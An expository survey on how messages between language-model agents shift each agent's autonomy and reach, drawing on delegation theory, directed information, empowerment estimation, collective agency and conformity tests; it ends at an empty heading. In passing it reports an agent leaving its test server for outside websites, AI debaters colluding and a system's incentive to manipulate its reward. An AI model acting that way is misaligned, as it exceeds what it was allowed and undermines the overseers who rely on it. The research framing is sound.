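# How communication between language-model agents raises or lowers each agent's agency

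## What it means for an agent to gain or lose agency

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues the text it is given. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so that its output leads to actions such as changing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Developers often assign several agents to one job, and each agent reads text that the others write. That text can expand what an agent is able to bring about, but it can also lead the agent to abandon its own judgement, role or task.

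The word "agency" has a long history outside computing. In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts for someone else, the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from that meaning and also gives the one used in computer science, where a software agent is expected to operate autonomously, perceive its surroundings, persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. An LLM agent in a team has to fit both descriptions, because it works for a principal, usually the person or company that deployed it, and has to manage much of that work without direction. A message from another agent can disrupt its work for the principal or its ability to manage that work itself.

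### How a peer's message reaches an agent

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the agent as a coordinating wrapper around an outside model. The wrapper describes the task to the model in ordinary language. The model returns text and, if the task requires tools, instructions for them, which the wrapper can approve or refuse. The wrapper then accepts or rejects the tools' results under its own policies, and the cycle repeats.

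On each pass the wrapper assembles a single text for the model, called the context. It contains the standing instructions, a record of earlier steps, the latest tool results and any messages from peers. A peer is another LLM agent whose messages or stored work the agent can read. In the basic design, peers have no separate channel, so their messages affect the model's next output by the same route as the developer's instructions. Developers do label passages by origin and train models to give the developer's instructions more weight, but this learned preference doesn't guarantee that those instructions will prevail. Models are also quite sensitive to small differences in how a prompt is worded, as Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*.

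Who reads whom depends on the arrangement. In a pair, the agents take turns writing to each other, as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent might. In a group discussion, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again, until a vote or a judge decides. In a hierarchy, a leader agent splits up the job, assigns the pieces to subordinates and collects the results, and the subordinates may never see one another's text. With shared memory, agents don't need to address one another. One agent leaves notes or code in a common store and another reads them later, perhaps with no indication of who wrote them. Many working systems mix these arrangements.

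### Autonomy and reach

An agent's effective agency is how far its actions follow from its own assignment and judgement rather than a peer's (autonomy), and how much those actions change the outcome (reach). Reach covers the range of outcomes the agent can bring about, alone or through peers. "Judgement" here means what the same model does with the same instructions and task when the peer sends no messages, and doesn't imply an inner life.

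A hypothetical example shows why the halves need separate names. Two LLM agents, a planner and a coder, maintain a shop's website. The coder's instructions tell it to speed up a sales report that takes forty seconds to load, and to choose the method itself. It reads the page's code and starts on a cache, which would store a copy of the finished report. The planner then writes that the delay comes from a missing index in the orders database. It tells the coder to drop the cache, add the index, and pass the change to the release agent, which will apply it that night. The coder follows these instructions.

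The coder has lost autonomy because the planner chose the method, which the coder would otherwise have chosen itself. But the coder's reach has grown, because on its own it would have changed one page, and now it changes a live database that the whole shop depends on. The planner's reach has grown too, because the coder carried out a repair that the planner had only described. A different message could increase the coder's autonomy and reduce its reach, for instance by telling it to pick any method but keep its changes on a test copy.

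The coder's account already allowed database changes, and the model could already write the one line that creates an index, so the message changed neither its formal permissions nor its skill. Without the message, though, it would not have produced that outcome. An agent can also have wide permissions and almost no autonomy, if in practice it does whatever the last message proposes.

An agency shift, a descriptive label rather than an established technical term, is a change in an agent's autonomy or reach that comes from communication with peers. To measure a shift, an experimenter needs a baseline run without the peer message or instruction under study. One baseline run is seldom enough, and a single transcript in which an agent changes course is not evidence of a shift, because the same model may act differently on the same input from one run to the next. If the coder builds a cache in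 seventeen of twenty runs without the planner's message and in two of twenty with it, the difference between those counts is evidence of a shift.

That difference could have two explanations. The coder may have deferred to the planner, or it may have used its own judgement, inspecting the database and changing its mind because the index was missing. A further set of runs can separate the two by having the planner send the same confident message when the index is present. If the coder follows the message just as often, it is deferring to the planner. An agent's influenceability is how much its actions change when what its peers say changes, and whether a high value is good depends on whether the peers are right. In information theory, plasticity measures how much an agent's observations shape its actions, and empowerment measures how much its actions can shape what it later observes. Conformity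 is narrower than influenceability and means replacing one's own answer with the answer peers give. In echoing, an agent abandons its assigned role and mirrors its conversation partner.

Whether a message reduces an agent's agency also depends on what the agent was assigned to do. If the developer had told the coder to carry out whatever the planner specifies, obeying the planner would have been the coder's own task, and the planner's message would not have reduced its agency. Such a coder has little autonomy from the planner to begin with.

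### Autonomy from whom, and for which task

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, described autonomy as relational and distinguished two kinds, autonomy from the environment and autonomy from other agents (social autonomy). He proposed a "double filter" architecture that keeps an agent in control of its beliefs and goals. The agent believes an outside claim only if the claim is relevant and credible, and promises or threats cannot make it believe anything. It adopts another agent's goal only out of its own interest. The basic loop of an LLM agent has no component of this kind. A peer's claims and requests arrive in the same text, and any filtering happens mostly inside the model.

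Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, worked out the relation for the case in which a client A gives a contractor B a task. They define a task as a pair (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that should result. In close delegation, A specifies everything and B only executes. In open delegation, A may specify only the result, and B has to find a plan. B's autonomy grows as the task becomes more open, as A leaves more decisions to B, and as A gives up or hands over more of the checks on the result. They describe B as autonomous "of A regarding that task", so a complete statement about autonomy has to name both the other agent and the task. In these terms, the developer had delegated the slow report openly, and the planner turned this into close delegation.

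B can also move the boundary of the delegated task. In literal help, B does exactly what A asked. In over-help it does more, and in critical help it gets the result by a different plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi also describe hyper-critical help, in which B serves an interest that A had overlooked and leaves part of the request undone. Conflict can then arise because B's change upsets the rest of the plan, because A doubts that it will work, or because B's role may not permit the initiative, even if the idea is good. The last case is the distinction between autonomy and permission again, seen from the client's side. Two years later, in *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) also gave weight to how free the contractor is to reopen negotiation.

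The concept of reach has a precursor in the same tradition. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) defines an agent as having power over a task when it has the ability and resources to achieve the goal in a given context at a given time, with a probability of success above some high threshold σ. An agent without that power depends on whoever has it. An agent's reach is the set of all outcomes for which its chance of success is above the threshold, including those it can achieve through others. The paper adds that an agent does not really have a power it is unaware of, so becoming aware of it can add power without any new skill or resource, as in the example of the coder and the missing index.

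Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) draw the distinction somewhat differently. In *Founding Autonomy*, they hold that acting within a group limits an agent's autonomy but may also supply powers and resources that increase it. They can describe both effects as changes in autonomy because their use of the term includes self-sufficiency, or not needing others to achieve one's goals. If reach is treated separately, we can say without paradox that the coder lost autonomy and gained reach.

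Social scientists Timaite and Castelle (2025) raise a more radical objection in *Agents without Agency*, arguing that individuals do not have agency in any amount. Instead, people attribute it to one another and to machines, and the attribution varies with the observer and the setting. They cite the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency is not a measurable quantity, and they suspect that talk of "increasingly agentic" models helps companies shift blame onto their products. Castelfranchi's relations differ from such attributions because B can need A for a task even if nobody has noticed.

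The objection weakens any attempt to give a model an agency score and use it across settings. It applies less to a comparison of one agent's conduct with and without a given message, since that comparison specifies the peer and the task and doesn't try to measure the agent's total agency. The baseline still calls for caution, because the experimenter decides what counts as the agent's "own" assignment, and that decision is itself an attribution.

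### An early measure from design conversations

*Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (Sharma, Rao and colleagues, 2024) measured agency by what each person contributed to a joint decision. The team recruited 33 interior designers and paired them at random for 83 text conversations. Each designer first wrote down a preferred chair for a given room, and the pair then had up to thirty minutes to agree on one design. Afterwards, each designer reported which components (colour, legs, material) had come from them, from the other designer, or from both. A designer's agency over a component was rated high if it came from them, medium if it came from both, and low if it came from the other designer. The team cut the conversations into 454 snippets, one per component, and labelled each for both designers, which gave 908 annotations.

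Annotators also rated four features of speech, adapted from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of human agency:

- Intentionality: stating a clear preference of one's own, as against accepting the other person's.
- Motivation: giving reasons for the preference.
- Self-efficacy: keeping to it over several turns after the other person has argued against it.
- Self-regulation: moving to a new preference of one's own or to a compromise.

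Designers with high agency over a component expressed strong intentionality 26.5% more often than those with low agency, and strong motivation 15.2% more often. Intentionality also had a significant effect in a regression on the features. Strong self-efficacy, meaning persistence, was instead associated with components that both designers had shaped, probably because long arguments happen when neither side gives way. Holding on to a preference is therefore separate from getting it adopted, much as autonomy is separate from reach. The data are correlational, and the annotators agreed only moderately on the four features (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.42 to 0.53).

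Sharma and colleagues then had pairs of language models talk about chairs, with each pair holding fifty conversations of six turns each. Instead of the questionnaire, they used a classifier trained on the designers' conversations to score agency from 0 (low) to 2 (high). GPT-4 scored highest of the six models at 1.11, and Guanaco-65b lowest at 0.91. Prompting made at least as much difference as the choice of model. GPT-3 scored 0.96 with a plain instruction to state and defend preferences, and 1.22 when the prompt also included conversation snippets from designers who showed the four features strongly. The classifier is not very accurate. Its macro-F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) is about 57 out of 100, compared with about 34 for guessing, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference. The prompting result has better support because thirteen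 designers who chatted with the systems also rated the version with the chosen snippets as having more agency.

The models are old by now, but the method is still useful. It attributes agency to the agent whose preference ends up in the shared result. Because it has no baseline run, it shows how influence is divided within a conversation, but not how the conversation changed either agent's agency.

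### Whether language models have agency at all

Some philosophers would object on conceptual grounds to describing language models as gaining or losing agency. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) tests LLMs against three conditions that embodied theories of mind set for autonomous agency. A model fails the individuality condition because it is not the product of its own activity. It fails the normativity condition because it does not generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails the interactional asymmetry condition because it is not the origin and sustained source of its exchanges with the environment. The paper calls LLMs "interlocutor automata", able to take part in conversation without being autonomous agents. An older position in the theory of software agents has a similar implication. *Autonomy* makes agenthood depend on adopting goals and autonomy depend on generating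 them. By that standard, a coder working to a developer's instructions has no autonomy that a planner could take away.

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) treats the agency of agentic AI as delegated human agency. In Fenoglio's view, to be an agent in the full sense is to hold a position in a practice where others can challenge one's commitments and impose sanctions. He holds that no behavioural evidence can show that a machine holds such a position, however capable the machine is.

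Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities, including representing the environment and learning from feedback. The last is autonomy, which means exercising the other six without outside control. On this account, a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner both have modest agency. Chai and Railton agree that humans mostly set the goals of present systems, but they don't think this rules out agency. They also point out that interaction among agents can produce effects that don't appear when each agent is tested alone, which is the practical reason for comparing runs with and without peers.

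The disagreement is over what makes goals and commitments an agent's own. Effective agency depends on whether an agent's actions still follow from its assignment, whoever wrote it, after a peer communicates with it. Barandiaran and Almendros can accept a finding about effective agency because it does not imply that the model makes its own goals, and Fenoglio can accept it because it does not settle who is answerable. But this neutrality also means that a measured loss of autonomy does not show that the agent was wronged, or that responsibility has passed from the people who deployed it. From the same log of the coder dropping its cache, Chai and Railton can say that an agent has become less autonomous, and Fenoglio can say that something else has displaced the purpose a developer delegated.

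## Theory of how much agents move one another

Comparing runs with and without a peer's message can show that the message changed what an agent did. Information theory provides a way to measure the size of that change in bits, and to separate the two directions of influence when two agents react to each other. It also explains why a record of what two agents wrote is a poor guide to how much one could have influenced the other.

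### Directed information

The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain an observer is about the outcome Y. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The mutual information between X and Y is the uncertainty about Y that disappears once the observer learns X:

I(X ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose a coder agent is equally likely to choose either of two repairs, and a planner's message lets an observer predict the choice perfectly. The mutual information between message and repair is then one bit.

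Mutual information has no direction, since I(X ; Y) always equals I(Y ; X). That is a problem for conversations. If the two halves of a transcript are strongly related, the coder may have followed the planner, the planner may have adjusted to the coder, or both. The information theorist James Massey introduced a quantity in 1990, directed information, that separates these cases. Let A send a message and B then act, for n turns. Write Xⁱ for A's first i messages and Yⁱ for B's first i actions. The directed information from A to B is

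I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(Xⁱ ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹), summed over turns i = 1 to n.

Each term measures how much A's messages so far reduce the uncertainty about B's next action, for an observer who already knows B's past actions. Conditioning on B's past excludes whatever B's own habits explain. If B repeats its first action for the rest of the conversation, every term after the first is zero, whatever A writes.

The flow from B back to A has a matching sum, which starts at the second turn because A writes first. Massey and Massey (2005) later proved that the two directed quantities add up to the ordinary mutual information between the two sequences. This result, the conservation law of directed information, lets one divide the whole statistical relation between the agents' outputs into a part that flows from A to B and a part that flows from B to A.

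### Plasticity and empowerment

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of agency on this quantity. An agent is any rule that takes the history so far and gives probabilities for the next action, and an environment is any rule that does the same for the next observation. The definitions don't require goals, learning or a particular kind of memory, but the sets of possible actions and observations must be finite. An LLM agent with a limit on the length of its messages therefore qualifies.

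Massey's formula only compares sequences that start at the first turn and have the same length. To ask whether a planner's instructions in turns 1 to 5 still affect a coder in turns 20 to 30, one needs separate windows. For messages in the window from a to b and actions in the window from c to d, Abel and colleagues define the generalised directed information as

I(X[a:b] → Y[c:d]) = Σ I(X[a:min(b,i)] ; Yᵢ | X[1:a−1], Y[1:i−1]), summed over i = max(a,c) to d.

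The sum now also conditions on the messages before the window opened, so that if an early message shaped both a later message and a later action, its effect on the action doesn't count as the later message's influence. The conservation law still holds, with mutual information conditioned on the same earlier events.

Plasticity and empowerment are the two directions of this flow. Let O stand for an agent's observations and A for its actions. Then

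- plasticity of an agent = the maximum of I(O[a:b] → A[c:d]) over a set of environments
- empowerment in an environment = the maximum of I(A[a:b] → O[c:d]) over a set of agents

An agent's plasticity depends heavily on the set of environments over which it is maximised. If the set holds one environment, plasticity is the influence that environment actually has on the agent. If it holds many, plasticity is the most influence any of them could have. Empowerment works the same way with a set of agents. The measure may be called realised when the set has one member and potential when it has many, a distinction that Philippe Capdepuy drew for empowerment in 2011.

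Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is never negative, and that in a given environment it is positive exactly when observations reduce uncertainty about the action on at least one turn. An agent has zero plasticity if it always takes the same action, or if its actions depend only on the turn number or on its own earlier actions. But a deterministic agent can be highly plastic, as a coder would be if it carried out whatever the planner specified. Adding environments to the set can raise the potential value but never lower it.

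The environment in these definitions can be another agent. When Alice and Bob only exchange messages with each other, each one's actions are the other's observations. Alice's plasticity is the flow from Bob's actions to hers, which is also the definition of Bob's empowerment, so the two quantities are equal over any choice of windows. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with poker. A player with more chips can place a wider range of bets, so as Alice's pile grows, so do her empowerment and her potential influence on Bob.

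The equality fits Falcone and Castelfranchi's view that autonomy is a relation between agents. An agent cannot be plastic toward a peer that has no empowerment over it. In a larger team, the coder's environment includes the planner, the database, the test results and anything else it reads. Its plasticity equals the combined empowerment of all of these, so a high value may not come from the planner. Plasticity also differs from lost autonomy, because it can be high whether the coder defers to the planner or uses its own judgement.

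### One bit from A to B

A case with one message and one action shows what the measure picks up. A tosses a fair coin and sends B the result, 0 or 1, as an instruction. B does as A says with probability p and does the opposite otherwise. Before reading the message, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about B's action. After reading it, the remaining uncertainty is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

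so the directed information from A to B is 1 − h(p). If p is 0.5, then h(p) is one bit and the message tells the observer nothing. If p is 0.9, then h(p) is about 0.47 bits, which leaves about 0.53 bits of influence. If p is 1, the influence is the full bit.

| What A sends | How often B does as A says | Directed information from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally often | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0 or 1, equally often | 90% | about 0.53 bits |
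| 0 or 1, equally often | 100% | 1 bit |
| 0 or 1, equally often | 0% | 1 bit |
| 1 in nine runs out of ten | 100% | about 0.47 bits |
| always 1 | 100% | 0 bits |

The fourth row shows that influence and obedience are different. An agent B that always does the opposite of what A says is just as predictable from A's message as one that always obeys. A study of conformity therefore has to record which way B moved as well as how much.

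The last two rows matter more for anyone reading logs. B follows every instruction in both, yet the measured influence falls as A's messages become less varied, and it reaches zero when A always sends the same bit. If that bit is 1, a reader cannot tell from the log whether B obeyed or would have chosen 1 anyway. The formula correctly gives zero in this case because it measures how B's actions vary with A's messages, and the messages did not vary.

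Abel and colleagues state the general result that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because such an environment offers no alternatives for the agent to react to. They avoid this problem by taking the maximum plasticity over a set of environments. If the set includes a second A that sends 0 and 1 equally often, the obedient B has a potential plasticity of one bit, whatever the first A sent. They connect this approach to causal intervention in Judea Pearl's sense, in which an experimenter changes part of a system from outside and observes how the rest responds.

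Estimates of influence from logs can also be too high. Suppose an error report leads the planner to recommend an index and leads the coder to add one without reading the planner's note. Across many such reports, the recommendations will predict the repairs, so a calculation that includes only those two sequences will assign positive influence to messages that had none. Conditioning on the past recommendations and repairs doesn't fix this, because that history leaves out the error reports that caused both.

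Randomising the message solves both problems. The experimenter keeps the task and the error report fixed, replaces the planner's recommendation with a different one in a random half of the runs, and compares what the coder does. Researchers therefore need to change messages to test an agent's influenceability, since they cannot infer it from even a very long log in which two agents agree.

### A ceiling on plasticity plus empowerment

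The most striking claim in the theory is that an agent cannot maximise its plasticity and its empowerment at the same time. For one particular agent in one particular environment, over the same window of T turns,

plasticity + empowerment ≤ T × min(log₂ |O|, log₂ |A|),

where |O| is the number of possible observations per turn and |A| the number of possible actions. (Abel and colleagues allow two different windows, and they write a window's length as its last turn minus its first. Read literally, that gives zero for a single turn, so it is safer to count the turns themselves.)

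Plasticity and empowerment measure information flowing in opposite directions between the same two sequences, so by the conservation law they add up to the mutual information between those sequences. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence, and the entropy of T choices among k options is at most T log₂ k, so the sum of plasticity and empowerment cannot exceed T log₂ k either. Plasticity alone can reach this bound, leaving zero empowerment, if the environment sends random observations and the agent copies each one as its next action.

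Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between plasticity and empowerment with a mouse in a corridor of numbered rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides the state of the light, so the mouse has no control but can keep learning from what it sees. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from watching it. The rooms in between mix the two conditions. Abel and colleagues suggest that designers should balance plasticity and empowerment, because an agent needs enough of the first to adapt and enough of the second to influence its environment.

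Under the theorem, an LLM agent can listen to its peers without losing control over its task. One reason is that the ceiling is high. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) has about 15.6 bits available per token, or about 1,560 bits for a hundred-token message, while choosing between a cache and an index takes one bit. An agent whose plasticity and empowerment are both far below the ceiling can increase both at once. Bits that determine an agent's wording also count the same as bits that determine whether it deletes a database.

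The ceiling also covers everything that passes through the agent's interface during one pair of windows, so it sets no separate limit on the coder's exchange with the planner. The coder could read the planner's advice in one phase and act on the database in the next. Abel and colleagues note that agents may alternate between phases of high plasticity and high empowerment.

The word "control" can also mean either realised or potential empowerment. Suppose the planner picks one of two repair methods by coin toss, the coder always follows, and the page's load time then reveals which method the coder used. The coder's realised empowerment over the method is zero, because an observer who has seen the planner's message can already predict both the repair and the load time. But the load time still depends entirely on what the coder does. The coder's potential empowerment, which is the maximum over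 all the policies it could have followed, is therefore one bit per repair, as it was before the planner wrote anything. The theorem limits realised quantities, whereas reach is closer to potential empowerment, so an agent that follows a peer completely loses its autonomy but can keep all of its reach.

### Estimating empowerment from what agents write

These quantities are easy to calculate for a coin toss but hard to calculate for agents that read and write paragraphs, and Abel and colleagues leave efficient estimators to later work. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents an efficient estimator, EELMA, for a related form of empowerment. EELMA uses recorded trajectories, which are sequences of observations and actions.

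Effective empowerment is the average of I(aₜ ; s* | sₜ), where sₜ is the present state, aₜ is the action and s* is the state at a randomly chosen later time, with near futures more likely than distant ones. It is high when knowing the action as well as the present state helps to predict the later state better than knowing the present state alone. It depends on the actions that the agent's policy actually produces.

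EELMA estimates how much an agent's actions influence later states. Counting how often each action leads to each state fails with text, because "the agent is at x=2, y=1" and "the agent stands at x,y=2,1" would count as different states. EELMA therefore first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then trains a scoring network to pick out the real later observation from decoys taken from other trajectories, given the present observation and the action. A second score does the same without the action. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores, which is larger when knowing the action makes the real later observation easier to recognise.

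Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two games where they could also compute the true values directly: Gridworld, where an agent moves around a small grid with boxes in it, and the Tower of Hanoi, where it moves disks between three rods. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values, where 1 would mean identical ordering. When a language model reworded the observations, direct counting was typically off by 0.30 bits in Gridworld and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA was off by 0.05 and 0.13.

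Empowerment also varied with the agent's setup. Removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its last three steps raised the Tower of Hanoi figure from about 0.3 to 0.4. Rewards rose and fell with empowerment across these variations. The work's main claim is that empowerment can therefore stand in for capability when nobody has specified a goal.

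The evidence from realistic tasks is more mixed. Song and colleagues ran four models on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites modelled on real ones. Empowerment and reward rose together in three of the four domains (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94), but the relation was flat in the shopping domain, where the agent has to reason about prices as well as navigate. Pooled over all domains, the correlation was only 0.39. Qwen2.5-32B had a high empowerment score on the Reddit tasks but did badly at them, because in 40% of its runs it left the test server for outside websites. The score reflected its influence over where it went, which had little to do with the task.

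τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work with software tools, produced another failure. On airline tasks, empowerment increased with model size (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 for three sizes of Qwen2.5), as did reward. On retail tasks, where the models solved only 3% to 7% of cases, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls, each of which returned a different error message, so their actions predicted what came next very well. A similar thing could happen in a team of agents if one of them provoked varied complaints from the others without getting anything done. An estimate of empowerment needs a measure of task success beside it.

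The result closest to an agency shift comes from a website that Song and colleagues modified so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use the administrator's panel. GPT-4o with one step of memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True mutual information cannot be negative; the minus sign comes from the approximation.) The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, probably because a username gives no access without the right password. The agent increased its reach by finding the information itself. If a peer had sent the password instead, comparing estimates with and without that message would measure the shift in reach, but Song and colleagues did not test this.

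The EELMA paper also acknowledges that its metric misses indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. In Abel and colleagues' theory, by contrast, influence over a peer equals empowerment. The two differ largely because they count different things as the future. EELMA was built to track the states of a website or a game, whereas in the Alice and Bob case the peer's replies are themselves the observations. Adding a peer's later actions to the recorded future might capture some of the missing influence, but it would still miss a changed belief that leads to no action within the recording.

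### When a group behaves as one agent

Measuring in bits how much one agent influences another does not show what the team as a whole is doing. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a behavioural criterion for when a group is itself an agent. A group qualifies if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of some goal successfully predicts what it does, including after someone intervenes on its members.

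One formal account represents a situation as a causal model with two layers. The lower layer contains events such as decisions and rewards. The upper layer contains the mechanism behind each event, which for a decision is the rule the decision-maker follows. A rule can respond to other rules, as when one player changes strategy because another has. A decision-maker counts as an agent with a given utility function if its rule is a rational response to that utility in every context, where "rational" usually means choosing the best reply to what everyone else is doing. Anything would pass this test with a utility function that assigns the same value to every outcome. An agent therefore counts as non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts.

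To test a group, one writes a second, simpler model in which a single decision-maker replaces the members. One mapping, τ, translates detailed outcomes into the terms of the simple model. Another, ω, translates interventions. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P(τ(V) after intervention y) = P(V* after intervention ω(y)),

where V stands for the events in the detailed model and V* for those in the simple one. In words, it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the members and then summarises the result, or summarises the intervention first and lets the single imagined agent respond. The equation has to hold without any intervention as well. If the imagined agent in a valid simple model is non-trivial, the group behaves as one agent with that agent's utility.

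Their main example is the actor-critic method of reinforcement learning. A critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part has the reward itself as its objective. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that in a one-step version of this system, a single agent that maximises reward is a valid simple model of the pair. This model captures the whole system's incentive to manipulate the state that produces the reward, which an analysis of the parts misses. The result also means that a group can acquire a goal while each member keeps to its own assignment and loses no autonomy.

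Two agents that share a goal may still not behave like a single agent. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1, and both receive 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If each makes the best choice it can while treating the other's choice as fixed, they can get stuck at 0 and 0, since neither gains by switching alone. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick 1 and 1, so the single-agent model predicts the wrong outcome and the pair fails the test. The pair passes if each agent instead assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt to its choice. Communication might have the same effect, for instance if one agent announced that it would choose 1 and the other believed it, though the formal example contains no messages.

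Exact agreement between two models is a strict requirement, so Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated how well a collective description can approximate a group. They created five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, each with preferences about pollution, and had each country set its pollution level by a voting rule. They then altered citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate each change into a change in the preferences of five imaginary national agents. The benchmark was a prediction that ignored the intervention.

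| Voting rule | Error of the collective model | Error when ignoring the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country maximises its citizens' total utility) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator (one citizen, drawn by lot, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first result was to be expected, because a country under that rule provably behaves exactly like one agent of the assumed form. The median vote result is more informative, because the collective model removed almost 89% of the error without such a guarantee. With a random dictator, treating the country as an agent was worse than ignoring the intervention. How closely the same citizens, with the same preferences, resembled a single agent therefore depended on how the rule combined their votes. In a team of LLM agents, the counterpart of this rule would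 be whatever turns many messages into one decision, such as a vote, a judge or a leader.

A further proposition is that, under some technical conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if all its members' rules are fixed, so that none responds to changes in the other members or in the surroundings. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could help with debate, a safety proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Debate fails if the two systems collude. But LLM agents do respond to what they read, so the proposition about fixed rules will rarely apply to them, and the work includes no experiment with language models.

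### Information that no agent carries alone

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, experimented with groups of LLM agents using a different measure, synergy, which is information that several agents carry jointly and none carries individually. In the simplest case, there are two independent fair bits and a target that is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. An observer learns nothing about the target from one bit but can work it out from both. The opposite of synergy is redundancy, in which both agents carry the same information.

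In Riedl's task, each agent in a group proposes a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents do not communicate, and they don't know how many others there are or what the others guessed. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. The task is difficult because similar agents make similar corrections. If two agents each guess 30 for a target of 80, the sum is too low, so both go up to 50. The sum is then too high, and they can swing back and forth. They do better if one keeps its guess while the other adjusts. In a pilot of 7,150 games played by groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

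The main experiments used groups of ten agents under three conditions. In the control condition, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. In the third, the agents received personas and an instruction to consider what other agents might do and how their own actions might affect the group. Riedl ran the experiments with GPT-4.1 and also with Llama, Gemini and Qwen models.

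He tested for synergy in several ways. One test takes two agents' current guesses and divides the information they hold about the pair's next guesses into four parts: what only the first agent supplies, what only the second supplies, what both supply redundantly, and what only the combination supplies. Another considers the whole group. With V for the group's error and X₁ to Xₙ for the individual guesses, it computes

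S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁), summed over all agents k.

A positive S means that the present error predicts the next error better than the agents' separate contributions can explain. A negative S is harder to interpret, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that carries it. If three agents and the present error all carry the same one bit of information about the next error, S is 1 − 3 = −2, and this negative value could hide real synergy. Riedl therefore added a third test of whether three agents together predict the next error better than the best pair among them.

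Estimates like these tend to be too high when the games are short, so he compared each with the same calculation on scrambled data. One kind of scrambling shuffled which agent made which guess, to test whether the pattern depended on stable roles. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which preserves each agent's own dynamics but destroys any alignment between them.

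Groups in all three conditions showed signs of synergy, but of different kinds. The control groups showed strong synergy over time but little coordinated alignment between agents. Personas gave the agents stable differences from one another. Only the groups with both personas and the instruction to think about others combined these differences with contributions that complemented each other in pursuit of the target. Synergy alone is therefore a weak sign of teamwork, since it also appeared in groups that were not coordinating toward the goal.

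*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the result in terms of dynamical systems, where the instruction acts as a control parameter that moves the group from a chaotic regime to a stable one. It also emphasises that performance improved only when integration and differentiation occurred together. The randomised conditions support the simpler claim that the wording of a prompt changed how the agents coordinated. Riedl says that he did not try to show that a team outperforms a single agent at this task, and that his measures establish order in time but not the direction of causation. The measures also do not meet Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion, which requires predicting how the group responds to interventions on its members.

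The agents sent no messages, so the experiment cannot show how messages affect an agent's autonomy or reach. They still influenced one another, much as agents can through a shared memory, because each agent's guess changed the sum, the sum determined the feedback, and the feedback changed everyone's next guess. A baseline without messages can therefore still include influence between agents. To measure what messages add, an experimenter has to keep the shared feedback in both sets of runs and remove only the messages from one.

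## Experiments with fixed questions, in which agents give up their answer to the group

Questions with known answers let an experimenter vary what peers say and keep everything else the same. The experimenter records an agent's answer alone, shows it the answers of several peers, and records its answer again. The psychologist Solomon Asch made this design famous in the 1950s. He asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several accomplices had all given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the group on about 32% of these trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses that figure as the human baseline for a test in which a language model sees seven peers give the same wrong answer.

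In many of these tests, the experimenter writes lines such as "Participant 1: C" into the model's context instead of using real agents as peers, so the model cannot influence its supposed peers.

An agent makes a harmful flip when it answers a question correctly alone but incorrectly after reading its peers' answers, and a useful flip when it goes from wrong to right. The harmful flip rate is the share of questions the agent got right alone that it then gets wrong, and the useful flip rate is the share it got wrong alone that it then gets right. An agent can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't change its score but is still a sign that its peers influenced it.

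### When listening pays

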